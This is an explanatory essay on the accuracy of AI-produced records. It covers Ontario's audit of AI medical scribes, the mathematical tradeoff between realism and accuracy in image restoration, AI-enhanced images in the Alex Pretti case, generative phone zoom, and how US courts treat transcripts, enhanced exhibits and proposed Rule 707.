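An AI scribe can make errors when it transcribes the conversation or when it writes the note, and a doctor who sees only the note cannot tell at which step an error occurred. In 2026, the Canadian province of Ontario gave an unusually detailed account of how a government tests and buys these products.

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 vendors whose scribes doctors could choose to buy. Before approving them, it sent each vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reports what they found. All 20 scribes made at least one kind of error:

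- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six of these did so in both.

The "no masses found" error resembles Whisper's "thanks for watching" in that each phrase is common in its kind of text. However, the audit does not establish what caused the scribes' errors.

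These figures are shares of products that made an error, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two conversations are too few to estimate any product's error rate. The test may also have understated errors, because the vendors produced the notes unsupervised. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

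The approved vendors had passed despite these errors because accuracy counted for very little. Supply Ontario scored the bids out of 530 points:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note templates, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
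| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |

Accuracy made up 4% of the total score, and a presence in Ontario made up 30%. A vendor needed 371 points overall, with no minimum on any single criterion. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have earned 407 points and won approval.

Ontario's scoring shows that inaccurate products can succeed even when nobody is choosing the most appealing notes. The buyer rewarded other things, most of all local business. An earlier stage covered the completeness of notes, but vendors only had to declare that their products met the requirements.

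Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes, think this trust in vendors' own statements is a bigger problem than the invented content. In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, published in Healthy Debate, they call for independent checks before the province buys a much larger system for patient records.

### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government purchasing, rejected the Auditor General's conclusions. He said that doctors always review the notes before making a decision and that the errors had arisen only in testing, at "the optional stage where we're reviewing the various scribes" (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). He also said that doctors with scribes were saving five to seven hours a week on average, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems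 with medical AI transcription tool*.

Crawford is right that the audit did not examine notes about real patients. The tests were also at least a year old by then, because the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) dates the recommendation of the 20 scribes to 2024. The vendors may have improved their products since. But the products had to go through these tests before doctors could buy them with the province's approval. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, pointed out that her own doctor was already using a scribe.

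The time savings matter, especially if doctors spend the extra hours with patients. But Crawford's figure does not show how much time doctors spent checking the notes, and careful checking would reduce the savings. Omissions are also harder to notice than strange sentences, particularly at the end of a long day.

The scribes also did not have to include a feature for doctors to confirm that they had read the notes. OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools, had told them to do so in its guidance. The Auditor General recommended making this confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether that was feasible for future purchases. It also agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave it enough.

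## Why can a better-looking image be less accurate?

Software that sharpens a photograph fills gaps with likely detail, much as a speech recogniser with no usable sound guesses likely words. Mathematical work on image restoration shows that when damage has destroyed part of a picture, the most realistic restoration is usually not the most accurate one.

### Accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved this by scoring restoration methods in two ways.

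*Distortion* is the average difference between the restored images and the undamaged originals. Engineers often measure it with squared error, the average of the squared differences between restored pixels and the true ones.

*Perceptual quality* is how much the restored images look like real ones, whether or not they resemble the originals. Imagine a judge who sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability

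1/2 + 1/2 × TV(real images, restored images)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the restored images have exactly the same statistics as real ones and 1 when the two groups don't overlap at all. At 0, the restored images are perfectly realistic, and the judge can do no better than guess which images are real.

If the record is a blurred photograph, distortion is the difference between the sharpened version and a sharp original that no camera captured. It is therefore closer to factual inaccuracy than to a lack of fidelity. The crisp "20 mg" in the sharpened photograph of the patient's packet is unfaithful to the blurred record, but it has no distortion if the strength really was 20 mg.

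The tradeoff function gives the best realism available for a given amount of error:

P(D) = smallest distance between real and restored images, among all methods with average distortion of at most D

Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D), the smallest shortfall in realism possible when distortion is at most D, never rises as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion allows every method that a tighter one did. They also prove that the most accurate method does not generally reach perfect realism, whichever measure of distortion a developer picks. The most accurate method may be perfectly realistic for one kind of image and one kind of damage. But if no other method is equally accurate, an arbitrarily small change in the images or the damage can mean that the most accurate method is no longer perfectly realistic.

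### A lost pixel

Suppose damage has wiped out one pixel, which was black (−1) or white (+1) with equal chance, and nothing around it gives a clue.

| How the software fills the gap | Average squared error | Best judge's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always grey (0) | 1 | 100% |
| Always white | 2 | 75% |
| Black or white at random | 2 | 50% |

Grey is always wrong by 1, so its average squared error is 1. A random choice between black and white is right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. Grey is therefore the most accurate answer, but the judge spots it every time because no real pixel is grey. Always choosing white produces a possible colour, but the judge still does better than chance because any black pixel must be real.

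When accuracy is measured by squared error, the safest answer is the average of all the possible images, which usually doesn't look like a real image. If a digit could be a 2 or a 3, for example, the average is a smudge. Software that produces a clear digit has to choose one of them, and when it chooses wrongly, its error is larger than the smudge's.

Blau and Michaeli also tried this on pictures made up of 100 small squares, most containing a handwritten digit and a few blank. They added noise, then restored the pictures. Averaging the possible originals produced blurry digits. Choosing the single most likely image for each square avoided the blur, but more squares came out blank as the noise increased. This was probably because the blank squares were all identical while the digits all differed, which made a blank more likely than any particular image of a digit. A method can therefore lose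 content from a record without producing any blur that would alert the viewer.

A blur or a grey pixel in an image shows that something is uncertain, as the word "possible" does in "possible pneumonia". Replacing the blur or pixel with a sharp detail removes that sign of uncertainty.

### What realism costs

Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest possible squared error, which is a loss of 3 decibels on the logarithmic scale engineers use for image quality. One way to stay within this limit is to pick at random from all the originals that could have produced the damaged image, choosing more likely originals more often.

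The lost pixel reaches the limit exactly, but the cost is usually lower. Suppose the surrounding pixels suggest a colour, and the suggestion is right a certain share of the time:

| Suggestion is right | Lowest possible error | Lowest error with perfect realism |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.0396 | 0.0400 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the suggested colour is right 90% of the time, the most accurate choice is a very dark or very light grey. Software that uses the suggested colour itself produces equal numbers of black and white pixels, as real pictures do, but it is wrong by 2 in one case out of ten, so its average squared error is 0.1 × 2² = 0.40.

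At 90%, realism raises the average error very little. But one pixel in ten is entirely the wrong colour, and a viewer can't tell which ones from the picture. If the pixels made up a digit on a medicine packet, someone could read the wrong dose.

A developer can also choose a point between the two extremes. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact cost for squared error when the Wasserstein distance measures realism. Roughly, this distance is how far the restored pixels would have to move to match the statistics of real ones. If the most accurate method leaves a distance of P*, and the developer will accept a smaller distance P, then:

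lowest error = lowest possible error + (P* − P)²

For the lost pixel with no clues, the lowest possible error is 1 and P* is also 1. Choosing at random between a dark grey (−0.5) and a light grey (+0.5) halves the distance and raises the error to 1.25. Choosing between black and white raises it to 2, so the second half of the improvement adds three times as much error as the first. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), which is about moving between accuracy and realism, still uses this formula.

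Blau and Michaeli found the same pattern in real software when they compared 16 methods for making an image four times larger, including EDSR, SRGAN and EnhanceNet, all long out of date. No method was best at both accuracy and realism. The most realistic methods had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones, which is close to the theoretical limit.

### Realism and invented detail

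A slight blur across a whole picture and a single invented object can have the same squared error. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies how unpredictable the error is, which it calls *uncertainty*. It starts from *inherent uncertainty*, which measures how widely the possible originals vary given the damaged image. No software can reduce inherent uncertainty, because it reflects information that the damage destroyed.

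Perfectly realistic restoration provably brings at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The true original is one unknown image among many possible ones. A perfectly realistic restoration is also one of these, and the software can pick the original only by luck. The error is the difference between the two images, so it is less predictable than either image alone.

"At least twice" is consistent with the earlier limit of "at most twice" because the two results measure different quantities, and Cohen and colleagues also use a stricter definition of realism. Blau and Michaeli require the restored images as a group to look like real images as a group, whereas Cohen and colleagues require the results for each damaged image to match the range of originals that could have produced it. Under this stricter definition, the software in the 90% example would have to choose the less likely colour one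 time in ten. That raises the squared error from 0.40 to 0.72, exactly twice the minimum of 0.36.

Cohen and colleagues also tested methods ranging from simple enlargement to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. All date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released newer ones since. None of the methods combined low uncertainty with high realism when enlarging photographs. When diffusion models filled in missing areas, the more realistic results were again more uncertain, but only by a few per cent.

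The researchers treat higher uncertainty as a sign of more hallucination, and the example images they chose support this. But they did not count invented objects, and their uncertainty figures are upper estimates because the true values are very hard to calculate for whole images. The proof gives stronger evidence that software must guess to produce realistic images than the experiments give about how often it guesses badly.

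### Where the tradeoff disappears

If the damage is reversible, software can undo it without guessing. For example, it can turn an upside-down photograph the right way up with perfect accuracy and realism. Both proofs exclude such cases because their inherent uncertainty is zero.

New information also helps, and a photograph may be sharper because it captured more of what was there. A second camera angle might settle whether the digit was a 2 or a 3, and a better lens might have prevented the doubt. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) credits that phone's larger telephoto sensor with improving detail and low-light pictures.

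The theorem also sets a limit that many products have not reached. Software that is both blurry and inaccurate can improve in both respects, so making its pictures more realistic does not necessarily make them less accurate. And because the theorem concerns averages, it cannot be used to tell whether a detail in a particular photograph is real. That requires comparing the photograph with what the camera recorded.

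### The enhanced still of the shooting of Alex Pretti

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. In a bystander's video of the scene, the frame about a minute in, as an agent held a gun close to Pretti, was dark and blurred. Someone enhanced that frame with AI, and the sharp version spread widely on social media.

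Fact-checkers compared an AI-enhanced image of the Minneapolis shooting with the video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that the general shapes match the real frame, but a kneeling agent has no head or hands, and the bottom of a man's boot has become something like a rock or a block of ice. Thompson, in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found another agent's hand where the missing head should be, with a visible wedding ring that the original was far too blurred to show.

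The most serious error in the enhanced image was the object in Pretti's right hand. The object resembles a handgun, and some viewers took it for one. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached agents with a handgun. Videos from several angles show him holding a phone before agents tackled him, and news outlets reported that an agent took his gun from a holster on his belt before the shooting. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that a retired general posted the image in response to statements by Trump administration officials. Briceño also found an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made or edited with its AI.

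Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat on the other side of the argument, displayed the same image in the US Senate while condemning the killing. He introduced it as "a photo of that scene", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor* reports that he accused the administration in the same speech of telling Americans "don't believe your eyes".

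According to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), Durbin's office later said that staff had not realised the image "had been slightly edited" and regretted the mistake. The edit changed the overall composition only slightly, but it altered the one object that could support or undermine the official account.

The wedding ring is an example of the tradeoff between realism and accuracy, because it looks entirely normal but nothing in the frame supports it. The headless agent doesn't show this tradeoff, since a body without a head is neither realistic nor accurate. Better software would have given him a head, making the picture more convincing but no better as evidence, because the face would still have been a guess.

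In an earlier case, the record contained no information about the detail people wanted to see. On 7 January, a federal agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good. The agent wore a mask in the video, so social media users asked Grok, the AI tool on X, to reveal the face. As with the lost pixel, the software filled the gap with something plausible, but a plausible face that is not in the footage can still belong to a real person. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reports that the image led people to blame the wrong person, and that the face did not match that of the agent the newspaper identified.

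Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that the Pretti image was more nuanced than many fakes because it mixed real and hallucinated elements. Calling it fake could sound like siding with the agents, but it was also wrong to call it real, so anyone who wanted to describe it precisely had to go through it detail by detail.

### Phones that fill in distant detail

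The person who enhanced the Pretti frame had to ask for it. Some phone cameras add detail as part of taking the picture.

In March 2023, Samsung faced a dispute over detail its phones added to photographs of the moon. A Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The photograph showed surface detail missing from the blurred picture. Samsung explained that its software recognised the moon and enhanced it, and that users could turn the feature off. The added craters could be accurate, because the moon always shows nearly the same face to Earth, but they were unfaithful to the blurred picture in front of the camera.

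Generative zoom extends the idea to subjects whose appearance is harder to predict. Google introduced it as Pro Res Zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro in August 2025, for zooming up to 100x. PhoneArena noticed that Google later renamed it Pro Zoom. The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, zooms up to 120x. Boone and Rathi (2026) note in a footnote to *The Pixel 11 series* that "results may vary" at this range.

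In its launch announcement, *Powerful and proactive*, Google said that the feature's generative model would "recover and refine intricate details". "Recover" implies that the details were already in the data. Google's explanation in *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, updated in March 2026, is more accurate. The software starts from the few shapes and colours available and "fills in the rest of the missing information", including detail that the sensor could not capture.

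Buildings and landscapes tend to come out well, but Android Authority saw a passenger jet rendered at 100 times zoom with very thin wings and an engine that wasn't attached to the wing. PetaPixel's reviewer found the Pixel 11 Pro's pictures usable, especially for social media, but text that was too small to read became nonsense shapes. Viewers can at least tell that those shapes are wrong. If a future model turned the same smudge into a neat number plate, the picture would look better but be more dangerous, because viewers could mistake the invented characters for real ones.

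Google does not apply the model to people, so a distant face gets more conventional processing. This avoids some of the worst errors, but the model still processes distant cars, and a wrong number plate can also implicate an innocent person. Google recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, where an invented detail such as a bird's feather harms nobody. But people also use their phones to record accidents and arguments with neighbours.

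A phone can also misrepresent a moment without generating any detail. On the Pixel 10, a feature called Auto Best Take turns on automatically for group photographs. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, it analyses up to 150 frames and blends several if no single frame shows everyone looking right. The result may combine real smiles that never happened at the same time. Most families want a holiday picture like that, but a photograph blended this way would be a poor record of how everyone reacted to an announcement.

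### The picture people remember

The makers have reasonable arguments for this. Isaac Reynolds, who manages Google's Pixel camera, told The Verge that phones have long used algorithms to improve detail, and that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts". Google also points out that ordinary digital zoom often produces photos people wouldn't want to share or print.

All phone photographs are processed, as Reynolds says, but older zoom software mostly leaves recognisable artefacts, such as smears and jagged edges, whereas a generative model's artefacts can look like real objects. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) similarly describes the new zoom as a shift because it reconstructs details the sensor can't capture. The writer John Scalzi called the results "Pictures, Not Photos", and AppleInsider discussed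 his example of three signs with indistinct text.

Users don't always prefer the generated version. In a poll after the first samples appeared, almost 85% of the Android Authority readers who voted thought the feature could be better. These were technology enthusiasts judging a few early pictures, so the poll is weak evidence of what ordinary owners think. Google has made some other generative tools less prominent. On the Pixel 11 Pro, users must use the Gemini assistant to add new content to a photograph, a change that PetaPixel's reviewer welcomed.

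Makers' most interesting argument is that a more appealing picture can be faithful to the experience, even if it isn't faithful to the light that reached the sensor. Reynolds told Wired in 2024 that edits can help people create a moment as they remember it, even if the result does not match any particular instant. A camera can certainly miss what mattered. A sunset may look dull in the photograph, and a child who spent the afternoon laughing may have blinked.

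The argument assumes that the memory stays the same while the picture changes to match it. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) tested whether the picture can also change the memory.

Researchers showed 200 people in the United States 24 photographs in two minutes, including pictures of a wedding, politicians and news events. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set of images, which differed between four groups of 50. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw the set with 12 of the 24 photographs altered using Adobe Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second videos that Luma's Dream Machine had generated from either the original or the edited photographs. Both companies have since updated their tools.

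Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether it had shown a military presence. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory. The table covers the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Confidence in them |
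|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.4 |

People who saw the edited photographs had about two-thirds more false memories than those who saw the originals twice, and people who saw videos of the edited photographs had about twice as many. Videos of the originals made no clear difference. Only people who saw videos of the edited photographs were significantly more confident in their false memories than those who saw the originals twice.

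The four groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited photographs. This suggests that the errors came from the edits rather than from differences in memory ability between the groups.

The experiment differed from looking through one's own holiday pictures. The photographs showed strangers, participants had seen each one for only a few seconds, and the test came minutes later. Some people may have remembered both versions and mixed up which came first. The researchers also chose edits that changed the meaning of a scene, which a zoom feature might do only occasionally. On the other hand, people usually look at their own photographs many times over the years, often after their memory of the day has faded.

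In all four groups, the second set of images carried a label describing them as enhanced, and the edits still affected people's memories. The researchers conclude that a label alone may not be enough. But because every group saw the label, the experiment cannot show whether it reduced the effect. The label also did not identify which images had changed or how, so participants had no way of knowing that they should doubt the added military vehicle.

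If these results carry over to personal photographs, a user's feeling that an enhanced picture matches their memory is weak evidence that the picture is accurate, because after enough viewings the memory may have come from the picture.

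## What do courts require of recordings, transcripts, summaries and enhanced images?

Courts have long had to decide when to accept a copy in place of a record. In US federal courts, the requirements under the Federal Rules of Evidence depend on the kind of copy and on what a party wants to prove. Most states have similar rules.

*Authentication* means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. A judge can still exclude an authentic item as hearsay, as unreliable or as too likely to mislead the jury.

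### The tablets conversation as evidence

Suppose the patient with the tablets sues. The doctor believed the patient had completely stopped taking the old drug and prescribed a replacement, and the two drugs together made the patient ill. The case depends on whether the patient said "most days". There are four versions of the conversation: the patient's phone recording, an AI transcript, the line in the medical file ("Patient stopped the medication in March") and a copy of the recording that was enhanced with software because a door slammed during the key words.

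To authenticate the recording under Rule 901(a), the patient needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. Testimony that this is the file from the patient's phone, and that the voices are the patient's and the doctor's, is usually enough. If no witness was present, as with many security cameras, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate the recording by describing the process that made it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result".

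The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) combines two questions, whether an item is genuine and whether the process that produced it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a debate about abolishing the provision for this reason. The committee's adviser warned that abolishing it could make the output of simple machines harder to authenticate.

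Rules 1001 to 1004 deal with originals and copies. A party who wants to prove what a recording contains must normally produce the original (Rule 1002). The patient can still describe the conversation from memory, because the rule applies only to proving the recording's content. A duplicate is a copy made by a process that accurately reproduces the original (Rule 1001). Courts admit it on the same terms as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to admit the copy (Rule 1003). An exact copy of the audio file qualifies as a duplicate, but a transcript doesn't, because it leaves out the voices, the pauses and the sound of the door.

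Rule 1004 lets a party use other evidence of a recording's content in place of the original if the originals are lost or destroyed, unless that party destroyed them in bad faith. The same applies if no court process can obtain the original, if the opponent has it and fails to produce it, or if the recording matters little to the case.

The first exception matters for AI scribes. Suppose a scribe made the only recording and automatically deleted it after writing the note. Routine deletion is not usually bad faith, so the court might accept the transcript or the note as evidence of what the recording contained, even though nobody could check either against the audio. The rules favor originals but don't generally require anyone to keep them before a dispute is expected.

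If the recording survives and is in English, federal judges generally treat it as the evidence and the transcript as a listening aid. They tell jurors to rely on what they hear if the two differ. If the parties disagree about the words, each can give the jury its own transcript, a practice a federal appeals court approved in *United States v. Onori* (1976). Jurors in the patient's case might therefore see both "most days" and "in March" while they listen to the slam, and so know that the wording is in doubt, which they would not learn from a single clean transcript.

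What a court requires of a summary depends on its use:

| Use of the summary | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| To prove the content of hundreds of hours of recordings that a court can't conveniently examine | 1006 | The summary is evidence, but the other side must be able to examine the originals or duplicates. |
| To help jurors follow recordings they have already heard | 107 | The summary is an illustrative aid, not evidence, and normally stays out of the jury room. |
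| To prove what the next doctor read in the file | 901 and 1002 | The line in the file is itself the record, whether or not it reports the conversation correctly. |

Rule 107 and the current wording of Rule 1006 took effect in December 2024. Before then, courts had often confused the first two uses. A ten-second remark is not voluminous, so the patient's opponent could not use Rule 1006 to replace it with a one-line summary. Even when the material is voluminous, a judge can exclude an inaccurate or argumentative summary.

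Rule 106 covers omissions. If one side plays or reads part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury also hear any other part that fairness requires. If the doctor's lawyer played only "I stopped the tablets", the patient's lawyer could have the rest played immediately.

The third row of the table shows that authentication does not prove a record is accurate. The line "Patient stopped the medication in March" is authentic because it is the note in the file, but it misreports the patient.

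The enhanced audio is the hardest of the four. Filtering out a steady hum might leave an accurate copy, but software that generates plausible words where the slam covered the speech doesn't reproduce the original. A court would want someone to explain what the software did.

### Two enhanced exhibits

In *State v. Swinton* (2004), the Connecticut Supreme Court decided what such an explanation should include. A jury had convicted Alfred Swinton of murdering Carla Terry, who was found dead in Hartford in 1991 with bite marks on her body. Prosecutors had used two kinds of computer image to link the marks to Swinton's teeth.

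The first was a photograph of the bite marks, enhanced with a program called Lucis. A digitised photograph contains more shades of grey than the eye can tell apart, and Lucis exaggerates the small differences so that people can see them. The state's witness knew the program well, explained how he had produced the images and testified that Lucis brought out existing detail without adding any.

The second was a set of overlays, made in Adobe Photoshop, that placed an image of Swinton's teeth over the marks. A forensic dentist presented them, but a colleague had operated the software. The dentist couldn't explain how the program worked or how accurate the result was.

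The court required testimony from someone who understood the process well enough to be cross-examined about it. It also listed what that testimony should cover: whether the equipment was standard and in working order, whether the operators were qualified and followed proper procedures for input and output, whether the software was reliable and run correctly, and whether the exhibit was the output in question. The court found that the enhanced photograph met these requirements but the overlays did not. It let the conviction stand because it considered the error of admitting the overlays harmless.

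Swinton's conviction was wrong. Later DNA tests on material from the bite marks excluded him, the dentist withdrew his opinion, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2018, after Swinton had spent more than 18 years in custody. Nothing in the later evidence suggests that Lucis invented detail. The enhanced photograph may have been faithful to the original, but the dentist was wrong to think that it could identify whose teeth had made the marks. A careful inquiry into how an image was made doesn't test the conclusion that an expert draws from it.

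Twenty years later, the defence in *State of Washington v. Puloka* offered an AI-enhanced video as evidence. Joshua Puloka was accused of killing three people in a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle, and he claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the shooting on a phone. A video producer hired by the defence sharpened the footage with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program.

The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the source, and Judge Leroy McCullough wanted to know where the extra detail came from. The producer had no forensic training and didn't know what videos the developer had used to train the program or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a forensic video analyst, testified that the program had removed information and created false detail, changing the shapes of some objects.

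Washington's courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires that experts in the relevant field generally accept a new method. McCullough found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the enhancement method. He also thought the video would confuse the jury, because the AI model used opaque methods to show what it "thinks" should be there. In March 2024 he excluded the enhanced version, but the defence could still use the original.

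*Puloka* is a trial judge's ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't mean that AI-enhanced video can never be evidence. A developer could run a program on degraded copies of videos, compare the results with the originals, and publish how often the program got details wrong. But a low average error rate wouldn't show what a man in a particular frame was holding.

### Rule 707

Both cases involved a witness whom the other side could question about the software. Rule 702, which governs experts, requires the party calling one to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. But the rule is about witnesses, and it isn't clear that it applies to results a machine produces without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives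 the example of a police officer who simply "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and reports the result. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

The committee's answer was a new Rule 707. It published a draft for comment in August 2025 and revised it on 7 May 2026:

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence", except from simple scientific instruments | Any "product of artificial intelligence" |
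| When it applies | A party offers the output without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same evidence | The same |
| What the party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, adapted and written out |
| How to show it | Not specified | Normally through an expert, with other proof only "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Warning the other side | Not specified | Reasonable notice |

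The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments on the published draft and held two hearings. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said courts were already seeing AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Many objections concerned the rule's scope. The phrase "machine-generated" could cover ordinary evidence that courts have accepted for years. But Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the rule would apply only to output that a party admits came from AI, so it would not help with a suspected fake. Proskauer also reports concerns that paying for technical experts would favour richer litigants, and that lawyers could use the rule to cause delay.

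The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but thought the text would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that describes how to offer AI output without an expert can look like an invitation to do so. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered this criticism by saying that "the status quo already allows this," in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply seems right, though it depends on judges applying the new requirements strictly. The revised version addresses the concern more directly by normally requiring an expert.

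The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records the group's endorsement of the rule and explains that supporters wanted to stop parties from using software to avoid the tests that human experts face.

Even if the revised rule takes effect, it may not cover most AI-produced versions of records, because it applies only where a person giving the same evidence would need to be an expert. Writing down a clear conversation takes no expertise, so an AI transcript of one would probably fall outside the rule, as would many summaries. The rule would more likely cover an enhanced image that supposedly reveals a blurred number plate, since courts already expect an expert to explain how such an image was made.

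The explanatory note with the revised draft is useful well beyond those cases, because it lists what judges should usually examine:

- whether the input was good enough, including whether the training data represents the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output
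- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has been told enough about how and why it works.

The Topaz program used in *Puloka* would have done badly on most of these, and several of Ontario's AI medical scribes would have had trouble with the second and fourth.

The note proposes that judges exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The output could still be admitted if an expert described the system's training and showed a low error rate in validation studies. The note also suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes, because jurors can't watch a machine being cross-examined.

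Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution, which is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them outside court, but Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Solum (2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's article in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. Furman's committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the hearsay rules already contain many exceptions for statements reliable enough to admit without cross-examination, and that these can help sort good AI evidence from bad.

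One advantage of his proposal for summaries and transcripts is that it would apply when a witness repeats what software wrote, whether or not the content is technical enough to need an expert.

### The October meeting

The committee decided in May not to publish the revised Rule 707 for another round of comment. It reported this to its parent committee for a meeting on 3 and 4 June. It planned to consult technology experts in the autumn before deciding whether the rule was needed. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

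The consultation took place in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on *deepfakes*, convincing fakes made with AI. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. These are predictions and impressions from two companies that make such models, but neither has an obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

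The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 at the meeting. In an abstract posted the same day, Bellin treats the rule as already dead, though the committee had decided to study it. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

The panel discussed a separate draft, Rule 901(c), which would raise the standard of authentication for some items challenged as AI fabrications. A party who says an item was fabricated by AI, "in whole or in part", would first have to produce enough evidence, beyond the claim itself, for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, and a witness vouching for it would not ordinarily be enough.

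If a lawyer offered the enhanced still of Alex Pretti as a photograph of the shooting, the opponent could put the original video frame beside it and point to the headless agent in the still. That would probably show that the image was partly fabricated, and the lawyer would then find it very hard to authenticate. If the lawyer instead called it "an AI-enhanced version of a frame from the video", the description would be true, and the dispute would move to whether an enhanced version proves anything. Authentication therefore depends partly on how the lawyer describes the image, and an accurate description makes an unfaithful image easier to authenticate.

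Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has listed facts that might support a claim of fabrication. They include odd or missing metadata (the information stored with a file about its creation), unexplained edits, gaps in the record of who has held the file, and a missing original when a party offers something derived from it. Most of these facts concern the file's history rather than how it looks or sounds.

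The committee has not approved the draft, mainly because judges have seen few such cases. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied (45% of those asked) had dealt with a claim that a photograph, video or audio recording was a deepfake. That figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged, but it suggests that federal judges have so far had little occasion to test AI-altered recordings.

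### Police reports drafted by AI

Legislators have moved faster on AI-drafted police reports, which juries rarely see. Several companies now sell software that drafts these reports from the audio of an officer's body camera. The reports are often inadmissible against a defendant at trial because they are hearsay, but prosecutors read them when deciding on charges, and lawyers rely on them when negotiating guilty pleas. More than nine in ten federal convictions come from pleas, so in most cases no jury hears the recording.

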